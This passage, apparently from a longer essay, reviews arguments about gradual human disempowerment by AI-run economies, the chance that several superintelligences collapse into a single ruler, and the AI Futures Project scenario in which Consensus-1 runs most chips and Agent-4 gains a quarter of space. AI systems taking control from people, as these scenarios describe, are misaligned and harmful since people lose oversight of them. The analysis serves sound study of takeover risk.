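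An obvious objection is that a company with an aligned AI could compete just as hard and then spend the profits on its human owners. If every company did this, the owners would end up alive and rich. This is a good answer to the part of the story in which companies stop serving anybody, but it is less convincing for the part about oxygen. An AI that faithfully serves its owner may still pollute air that everyone breathes, and people who own no shares have no company working for them. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align each system.

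*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. About 60% of American national income has long gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse to shoot. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them. If AI does the work and the policing, every government could be in that position.

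Voters could demand a share of the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues think this might only move the problem, because people who live on government payments depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that gain from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect it, and none of this requires an AI to want power.

The process could be pleasant for a long time. Suppose AI-run businesses control 1% of the world's wealth and grow by 30% a year, while the wealth that people control grows by 5%. The two would be equal after about 22 years. People would by then be almost three times as rich as at the start, so many would see little reason to object, even though their share of total wealth would have halved and be falling quickly.

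The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories like this assume societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious resistance. In his view, they include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of AI could cause political upheaval well before AI was capable enough to justify it.

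Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure from one part of society would weaken resistance in the others. But Jedlička is right that they describe that resistance far less thoroughly than the forces against it. His objection weakens any claim that the decline is inevitable and makes a smooth decline seem less likely. It doesn't make a good outcome seem much more likely, because a major conflict over AI could end in a sensible treaty or in a war.

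Gradual disempowerment would also make the first superintelligence much less important. Humans could lose control without any system gaining a decisive lead, and aligning the first system would not remove the competitive pressure on later ones. A single benevolent power could restrain that competition, which is the best argument against assuming that several systems are always safer than one.

### A single winner could come later

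A world that starts with several superintelligences may not keep them. One could pull ahead later, or they could merge, or they could set up a common authority to avoid fighting. If a balance between them has a 3% chance of ending in a singleton each year, the chance that it has done so within 50 years is

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

But the yearly risk might fall as the systems strengthened their defences and got used to one another. People have underestimated how long an unstable balance can last. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these had happened by 2000, although several countries had nuclear weapons.

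Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models have only one round, so whoever survives the first clash survives for good. They say later work could drop this assumption. With more rounds, the first system can fail to win early and then lose its lead, especially if a rival has more chips or more human support. The eventual winner might not have existed when the race began, and people might have had years to learn from earlier systems before building it.

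In the AI Futures Project's story, a system called Consensus-1 ends up running on most of the world's AI chips and enforcing the rules for everybody else. Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher, never rules anything by itself, but it gets a quarter of space because it helps to design Consensus-1.
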